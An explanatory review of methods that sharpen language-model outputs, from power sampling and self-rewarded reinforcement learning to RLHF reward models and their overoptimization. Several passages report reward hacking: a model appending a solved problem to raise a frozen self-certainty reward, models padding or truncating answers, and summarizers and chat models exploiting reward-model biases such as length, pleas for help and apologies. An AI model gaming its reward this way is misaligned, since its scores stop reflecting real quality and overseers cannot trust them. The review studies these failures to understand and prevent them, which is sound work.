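On the base model, Power-SMC scored 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling. Repeated selection, which doesn't target the power distribution, scored 6.9 points higher. Selecting complete answers by total log-likelihood gave no improvement on this model, probably in part because the total favors short answers.

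Ji and colleagues' results also suggest that likelihood is a weak way to choose among finished answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the most likely of 32 answers was right 68.4% of the time, slightly less often than a single low-temperature answer. A majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.9% of the time. Voting beat GRPO and every power sampler in their comparison, but it only works when answers are short enough to match.

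Better samplers may still have an advantage over simple selection. Zhou and colleagues observed that Karan and Du's sampler rewrites from random positions, most of which come after the model has chosen its approach, so it usually changes the details of a solution. Their version rewrites from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just risen sharply, and it raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 73.1% to 79.0%. In most settings, it also beat best-of-N selection based on average log-likelihood while using about the same number of tokens. They didn't compare it with repeated selection of partial answers, so their result limits the scope of Talwar and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't refute it.

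### Training with log-likelihood as the reward

The power distribution is also what reinforcement learning aims for when the reward is the model's own log-likelihood. Putting the reward log q₀(y), where q₀ is the reference model, into the first section's formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

q\*(y) ∝ q₀(y) × exp(log q₀(y)/β) = q₀(y)^(1 + 1/β)

This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Tomihari and Sato. The reference model's probabilities take the place of an answer key, so a response that was already likely under that model earns a high reward.

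Talwar and colleagues used the result to target the power distribution through training instead of sampling. They raised α in stages from 1.5 to 4 and could measure how close the model was to the target during training. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short answers, and they reported no score for it.

A numerical example shows why the power distribution itself favors answers without working. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to one such answer and spreads the other 99% evenly over 10¹⁴ worked solutions. Setting α = 4 raises each probability to the fourth power, so the bare answer has a weight of 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸, while the worked solutions have a combined weight of about 10¹⁴ × (10⁻¹⁴)⁴ = 10⁻⁴². The bare answer therefore takes almost all the probability, for the same reason that the empty string can be a translation model's mode. Karan and Du's sampler, however,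 produced slightly longer answers than ordinary sampling (679 tokens versus 600). Talwar and colleagues conclude that the inference-time methods avoid the collapse because they never reach the power distribution.

On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the same training gave the best scores of any method, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had already taught the model a sensible response length, which fits Yoshida and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models have far fewer empty modes. It also means part of the standard for good outputs came from the examples of good responses used in that tuning. But Phi-3.5-mini, which is also instruction-tuned, reached only 43.6% on MATH500 with this training, below Power-SMC and both forms of best-of-N.

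Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained base models toward the power distribution without a collapse. The model generates 16 answers to each training question, a frozen copy of the original model weights them by their likelihood, and the model trains most on the highly weighted answers. On 200 MATH500 problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score at a temperature of 0.25 from 70.1% to 78.5%. Training used no reference answers, and the model generated only one answer per problem at test time.

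They prevented the collapse and got the training to work partly by correcting the weights so that an answer gains nothing by stopping early. Likelihood alone doesn't supply this correction. For models whose outputs had little variety, they also needed an extra term that kept each next-token distribution close to the original model's low-temperature one. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 4.75 points on MATH500. The trained models probably stayed well short of the target. In a separate experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training sharpened the distribution by the equivalent of a power of at most about 2, although α was 4.

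### When likelier answers are better answers

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, worked out when sharpening helps. Let P be the probability that a sample from the power distribution is correct. As α rises, P changes at the rate

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-likelihood of correct samples minus that of incorrect ones. More sharpening helps when correct answers are more likely on average than incorrect ones, and hurts when they are less likely. In the misconception example, where a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, the power distribution at α = 4 gives it only 3% of the time.

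Sharpening can lower accuracy even when the model's majority answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time, through six different solutions with 10% probability each, and a wrong answer 40% of the time, through a single solution. A majority vote on the final answer would be right, but the power distribution at α = 4 gives the correct answer only about 2% of the time, because it sharpens the probability of each complete solution separately, without first adding up the probabilities of solutions that agree.

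The best α also differs between problems. Xiao and colleagues tested five values on 20 MATH500 problems and found that one problem reached its best accuracy only at α = 16, while another reached 100% at α = 2. Their adaptive sampler has no answer key to estimate δ, so it raises or lowers α depending on whether the more likely answers are also the ones that other samples agree with. It scored 81.4% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.8% for Karan and Du's sampler. But it ends with a majority vote, and majority voting alone scored 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' test, so adapting α probably accounts for only part of the gain.

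The evidence for sampling likely outputs more often is strongest in competition mathematics, where several groups found gains over low-temperature sampling. Zhou and colleagues' rerun found smaller gains in programming, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B scoring 59.8% against 55.8% on HumanEval. The evidence is mixed for science questions. Karan and Du's sampler beat low temperature on GPQA in their own test, but in the rerun it scored 32.4% with the same model, compared with 33.1% at low temperature. For open-ended requests, the only supporting evidence is the small differences on AlpacaEval.

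Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Ji and colleagues also tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and their sampler scored 74.8% on MATH500, compared with 68.2% for low-temperature sampling. A model already trained on checked answers gains less. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, their sampler raised the MATH500 score only from 49.2% to 50.2%, and low temperature lowered it to 41.2%. They also warn that sharpening could amplify a base model's biases and hazardous knowledge as effectively as its mathematical ability, and recommend applying it only to models that have had safety filtering or instruction tuning.

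## Training a model on its own confidence

Reinforcement learning with a model's own log-likelihood as the reward trains the model toward the power distribution, which concentrates probability on outputs that were already likely. Researchers have tried several other rewards that need only the model's own outputs. On mathematics problems, some of these rewards raised scores almost as much as rewards from an answer key, but the gains often didn't last.

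### Rewards a model can compute by itself

Suppose a response has T tokens, y₁ to y_T, and let qₜ be the model's distribution for the token at position t. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards:

- self-certainty: (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ qₜ), where U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability
- token entropy: −(1/T) Σ H(qₜ), where H is the entropy
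- average log-probability: (1/T) Σ log qₜ(yₜ)
- sequence probability: q₁(y₁) × q₂(y₂) × … × q_T(y_T)
- majority vote: 1 if the response's final answer is the most common one among N samples, and 0 otherwise

Self-certainty and token entropy measure how concentrated the model's distribution is at each position, whichever token it picks. Entropy depends mostly on the few plausible tokens. Self-certainty averages −log qₜ over all tokens equally, so it depends mostly on how little probability the model gives the tens of thousands of unsuitable ones. Average log-probability and sequence probability score the tokens the model wrote, and the majority vote uses only the final answer.

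### Early gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward, in a method they call Intuitor. They ran GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems and replaced the score from the answer key with self-certainty. These are the percentages Qwen2.5-3B got right on two mathematics tests and two tests of programming:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
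|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Models trained on self-certainty scored within a few points of those trained with the answer key in mathematics and did better in programming, which none of these models had trained on. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved far more, from 9.0% to 53.0% on MATH500, but it had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give a proper response.

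The model that computes the reward has to be updated along with the model being trained. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model to compute self-certainty, the trained model learned within about 100 updates to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploit when the current model computed the reward.

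Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used majority votes to train models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the responses, with a reward of 1 for matching the label. These are the scores before and after:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
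|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The trained model can outperform the vote that supplied its first labels. On AMC, another mathematics contest, a vote over 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training was right 50.8% of the time. After training, single responses were right 68.1% of the time. (He and colleagues report this comparison and label it AIME 2024, but the figures match the AMC results.) The votes improve as the model improves, and what it learns on one question can help with others.

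Zuo and colleagues also argue that wrong labels do less harm than one might expect. On AIME 2024, the initial votes were right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those based on an answer key. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the wrong label and correctly earned 0.

The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose the most common answer to a question is wrong and has 17% of the responses, while the right answer has 5%. The vote gives the correct reward to the other 78%, which are wrong and earn a 0, but it gives a 1 only to wrong responses and a 0 to the right ones. Training on this question still favors the wrong answer. The gains more likely come from questions where the vote was right, and from habits that carry over between questions.

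### Why these rewards amplify what the model favors

Training on a model's own outputs can't add information that the model lacks, but *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how it could still help. Computing the likelihood of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response can be extremely hard. A model may therefore assign a good response a relatively high likelihood and still rarely generate it. Training can make such responses common, which removes the need to search for them each time.

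Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward responses it scores highly itself. The score can be the response's likelihood, another measure of confidence or the model's own judgment of the response. Their simplest method samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the model on it. All such methods assume that the score correlates with quality. In one check on mathematics problems, Phi-3.5-mini assigned noticeably higher likelihood to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones.

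When the assumption fails, the same process makes the model worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote over many samples makes the wrong answer the label. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum multiplies the odds of the label by e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the wrong answer goes from 60% to 92%. If the process repeats with each new model as the reference, the wrong answer reaches 98.8% and then 99.8%. With only 8 samples per question, the right answer wins the first vote outright about 17% of the time, so training can occasionally reinforce the right answer by chance.

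He and colleagues prove a general version of this for majority voting. They assume that the most common answer to a question never changes and that every update makes some minimum progress toward the optimum. The probability of that answer then converges to 1, and near the end the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. If every round reaches its optimum, the factor is e^(−1/β), or 0.14 in the example. The responses that remain keep the relative proportions they had at the start. In a test on single problems with 1,024 samples each, the leading answer to one problem rose from 12.7% to 99.8% of responses in 50 steps.

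The proof that He and colleagues give for token entropy, average log-probability and sequence probability is only a sketch. It doesn't cover self-certainty, because an unlikely response can also contain positions where the model's distribution is highly concentrated.

The proof assumes the reference model is updated each round. If it were fixed, the wrong answer's probability in the example would stop rising at 92%. In practice, fixing the reference model offers little protection because typical penalties for moving away from it are weak. Zhao and colleagues used β = 0.005, which makes e^(1/β) equal to e²⁰⁰.

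*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a label only when the vote is decisive, and otherwise using the votes to rule out answers. This would avoid training the model toward a wrong answer that gets 60% of the votes, but it wouldn't prevent training toward a misconception that the model repeats 95% of the time.

### The rise and fall of scores

He and colleagues tested the five rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 8 responses per problem. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 responses to each question. They tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses separately for each reward.

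Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on true answers, but later the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting tested. With 32 responses per problem, the model collapsed within 180 steps, while with 8 or fewer it lasted through one pass over the data. A KL penalty at β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With all the most stable settings combined, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

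The rewards failed in different ways, which mostly follow from their formulas.

**Rewarding sequence probability made the model confident and its answers too short.** This reward is the likelihood of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, so it favors short outputs, as with the empty translations. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 100-token answer gets 0.00003.

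**Rewarding low token entropy or high average log-probability led to padding.** Both measures are averages over tokens, so adding very predictable text raises the reward. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens that average −0.02 raises the overall average to −0.26. Repetition is an easy way to pad because each repetition makes the next one more predictable.

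**Majority voting and self-certainty decayed slowly.** Voting on final answers does not directly reward a model for shortening or padding its working, so the main way to exploit it is to agree on wrong answers. He et al. suggest that self-certainty is gentler because it only pushes each distribution away from uniform, instead of directly raising the probability of the chosen tokens. But self-certainty is still an average over tokens, and a model can exploit it by adding text, as the appended problem in Zhao et al.'s experiment shows. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to make the gains last by replacing the average with comparisons between responses at several levels of certainty.

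The theorem doesn't fully explain the collapse. If training only strengthened the leading answer to each question, the model would stay right wherever its first majority was right, and accuracy would level off. But He and colleagues count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards match those from an answer key, so almost all of a collapsed model's responses agree with the vote and are wrong. The model must have lost many correct answers it originally favored. A bad way of answering learned on some questions can spread to the rest, and a model that gave the same answer to every question would earn the full majority-vote reward.

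He and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, but their results don't fully support that. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run, although it might have collapsed in a longer one. Training with self-certainty as the reward was stable however many responses they sampled, but it brought little improvement.

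### Where the method remains useful

Small datasets prevented the collapse. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the model learned to exploit the vote. The final KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 with 32 problems, about half of what it was with 512. He and colleagues think a small dataset lets the model memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior.

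This makes it relatively safe to train on test questions, as Zuo and colleagues did. With majority-vote training, accuracy on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 rose and then held steady, and scores on AIME 2024 also improved.

Training can even help when almost all the labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems where the starting model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. The improvement can't have come from correct answers, so training must have strengthened some more general behavior.

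Experiments on single problems are consistent with this account. He et al. trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of its original answer, right or wrong. Training on six problems where the model's favored response was mostly wrong nevertheless corrected its answers to two other problems. This result is weak evidence, because the model's most confident response to those two problems was already known to be usually right.

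He and colleagues also propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on checked answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. However, the collapse times form two clusters, at 14 to 22 steps and 112 to 195 steps, so there is little evidence that the test can distinguish between models within a cluster. He and colleagues say the test needs no answer key, but their definition of collapse compares the rewards with true answers.

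### Random and wrong rewards

An improvement after training doesn't show that the reward contained information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, including some that were deliberately useless. These are the gains on MATH-500:

| Responses that earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
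| Those matching the starting model's majority vote | 27.1 |
| Those matching a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse.

In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's cap on how much a token's probability can change. Without the cap, random rewards should cancel out on average. With a cap of 20%, for example, a token's probability can rise from 0.1 only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1. The cap therefore limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones, so random updates favor what the model already tends to do.

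For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such tendency is to write Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on useless rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. That increase can't be the whole explanation, because if accuracy with and without code stayed the same, going from 65% to 90% would add only about 8 percentage points to overall accuracy, and even 100% would add less than 12.

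Memorization may account for some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%, which suggests Qwen had seen them in pretraining. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewards based on the true answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

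According to the review, the question is still open, partly because other researchers argue that the effect of the cap is too small and have found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the prompt matters too. Training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

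Weak baselines also exaggerate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. In most of them, the starting models scored well below their official or standardized results, and some trained models did worse than a properly tested starting model. Zuo and colleagues' starting score of 46.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 also looks low, since the same model scored 68% to 69% in the low-temperature tests in the previous section. That difference is more than half of their reported gain, which brought the score to 83.4%.

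Researchers also disagree about whether the gains extend to other model families. Zuo and colleagues report that their method improves Llama and Mistral models, and Zhao and colleagues report gains for Llama and OLMo. But when Shao and colleagues tried Zuo's method on ten models, it consistently improved Qwen models and often brought no gain in other families. A convincing test of a confidence reward would need several model families, questions newer than the models, and a comparison with random rewards.

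### Asking the model to check its answer

A model can also judge its finished answer, which may work better than measuring its confidence if checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the expression used each number exactly once and equaled the target. It received the reward if it answered yes.

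This self-verification reached much higher accuracy than training on average log-probability on both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Around step 200, the rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but they recovered, and true performance kept rising. Instruction-tuned models did better. The 1.7-billion-parameter one rose from just above 60% to over 80% and worked with both checking prompts, while the base model worked with only one.

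This is good evidence that a model's explicit judgement can be a better reward than its confidence, but only for one puzzle. He and colleagues compared self-verification with a reward that tends to cause repetition, not with majority voting or self-certainty, which had kept working for longer. Countdown answers can also be checked with simple arithmetic, whereas Chen and colleagues' small Qwen models were poor judges of solutions to ordinary mathematics problems before training.

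He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, on the grounds that the puzzle's rules determine what is correct. But the same network applies those rules and can get them wrong, so Huang and colleagues' definition of sharpening would include self-verification. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to check answers before they count toward the vote, which can stop a popular wrong answer from becoming the label. For some tasks, a program can do the whole check without an answer key, for instance by testing a proposed integral numerically at a few points. Such a check is a direct evaluation function, and it doesn't become less reliable as the model changes.

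## Summaries trained on human comparisons

A program can check a Countdown solution but not the quality of a summary of somebody's request for advice. People, however, can usually say which of two summaries they prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used such choices to train models that summarize Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They fitted a reward model to the choices and then trained a summarizer to earn high rewards from it. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chat models.

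### Why imitation fell short

The usual approach was to fine-tune a model on human-written summaries with the cross-entropy loss. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out that this loss doesn't distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every summary in the data, including the bad ones. And a model trained only on human text can make mistakes when it continues from its own words.

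Human-written summaries can be poor. On a standard dataset of news articles, raters gave the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7 and the article's first three sentences 6.23. The three sentences were longer, which explained most of the difference, but they still scored slightly higher after correcting for length. The researchers looked at 20 cases where raters strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated them perfectly would do no better than one that copied the article's first three sentences.

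### Collecting the comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues started from 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author. They kept only posts whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. Raters first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant. They then read the post and chose the better summary. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

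In an earlier project, raters liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. This time the researchers wrote detailed instructions, trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. The raters' standard for a good summary therefore came largely from the researchers.

Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. When researchers discussed a comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Many disagreements may therefore have come from oversights, although people can also persuade one another to agree during a discussion.

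Some comparisons made raters weigh coverage against accuracy. In one post, a bride whose mother had left when she was 14 feared crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses. One summary gave the general picture but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offense. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second.

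### From choices to a reward

The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Suppose each response has a positive strength s, and that people prefer A to B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% prefer the better response, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%.

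Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their probabilities multiply, so taking minus the logarithm and averaging over N comparisons gives the loss

−(1/N) Σ log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(w) − r(l))))]

where w is the response the rater preferred and l the other one. This is the cross-entropy loss again, but for predicting a person's choice instead of the next token. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned summarizer with an added layer that outputs a single number.

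The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every summary of a post doesn't change it. The reward can rank two summaries, but it has no natural zero that separates good from bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the model's assumptions: a single number captures everything that matters to raters, preferences are never circular, and choices don't depend on who makes them. All of these often fail. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, which adds up to 1. Equal rewards predict the same total (1/2 + 1/2), so the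 fitted rewards are all equal and the model predicts an even split on every pair.

Three groups of equal size could produce this cycle if one ranked the responses A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. The fitted rewards would be the same as if everyone had chosen at random, even though everyone has clear preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices can't reveal such groups, and that detecting them requires rankings of at least three responses.

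Training can amplify a majority preference. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted reward gap between them is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Under the formula for the penalized optimum, this gap multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/0.05), or about 3,300. A model that initially wrote A and B equally often would, after training, write B about once in 3,300 tries, although 40% of raters prefer it.

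Cycles occur in real preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a set of reward models, reports them in near ties, in subjective tasks and where groups of raters disagreed. When a label in a cycle contradicts a trusted reward model, the paper's pipeline corrects the label or gives it less weight. This improves the fit but can discard real differences of opinion.

Such differences are easy to miss in summary statistics. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same order. A reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so the matching rankings are little evidence that the two groups' judgments would train similar reward models.

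### How good the summaries were

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only to imitate references, the rate was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, it was about 70%. Raters gave 45% of that model's summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the references.

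Length accounted for part of this success, because the feedback models had learned to write longer summaries within the limit. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each choice from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. When they set the lengths equal in the regression, the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitating model.

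The feedback model also summarized news articles, which it had never been trained to do. Its summaries were almost as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news, and about half as long.

The experiment doesn't show that models learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations of equal quality. The models trained by imitation learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the models trained on feedback benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained raters. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have required paying the same raters to write summaries, which they couldn't afford.

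### Pushing the reward too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the reward by training summarizers against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Raters liked the summaries more after light training of the summarizers. With further training, the reward model's predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell, and eventually a higher reward went with worse summaries.

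One Reddit user had left a password on a work computer, and their replacement was using it to watch Netflix all day. The most heavily trained summarizer's output included "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", followed by swearing and a plea for help. Its summaries of other posts followed almost the same template. The summaries were long and ugly but still gave a rough idea of each post.

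Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labeled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimized a language model against each proxy. They then treated the gold model's score as the true quality.

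They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n selection on the proxy reward and by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy (this β is unrelated to the KL penalty). Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak comes at a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. The proxy's own score kept rising roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

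These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for individual prompts are less regular. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Responses to choose from | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

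The gold model scored "pothole" higher than the usual answer, "sponge", so it is only a proxy for the truth. But Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human raters.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in quality to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length long after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy is real on average, so quality would improve more slowly than the proxy suggests but never decline.

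### Can better reward models delay the peak?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, peak quality rose smoothly with the size of the proxy. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model started from a higher score and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak should depend on the amount of data. They model the quality of each response as a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so they can support a gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M). Separately, a model with a divergence of K from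 its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so increasing K much beyond log M brings no benefit.

The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). When the labels had no noise, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either curve. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about a quarter.

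The experiment used best-of-n selection and reweighting of existing responses, without further training the language model. Each set of 300 comparisons came from a new prompt, so the result may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have.

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the common rules for combining their scores, which are to take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If four models give a strange summary 5, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 2 and the lowest score is 1, so the model that mistakenly gave it a 5 has little or no influence.

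*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that an ensemble almost always beat a single reward model. With best-of-n selection, the lowest-score and variance rules prevented any decline within the range tested. With reinforcement learning, they reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it completely.

But if all four models have learned to overrate long answers, they will all give a padded summary a 5, and none of the rules will detect a problem. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't end it, because their members shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) discusses work by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. They attributed this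 partly to the members all starting from the same language model. Ensembles are therefore worth using to guard against individual models' mistakes, but they protect poorly against biases the models share.

### Length and other shortcuts

Stiennon and colleagues had people improve existing summaries with small edits, then asked other people and the reward model to compare the two versions. The table shows how often each preferred the improved version:

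| Effect of the edit | Other people | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model recognized improved summaries as well as people did when the edits added words, but much less well when the edits removed them. It preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only slightly more often than chance. A smaller reward model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. A similar preference may explain why the over-trained summarizer kept producing pleas for help.

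Later work has found other shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph count, exclamation marks and bold text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, and the language model then exploited this.

Developers have mostly tried to correct for length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the data. It also fits the reward as a quality score plus a constant times length, so the length term accounts for raters' general preference for long answers. A method called ODIN trains separate outputs for quality and length and discards the length output before optimization.

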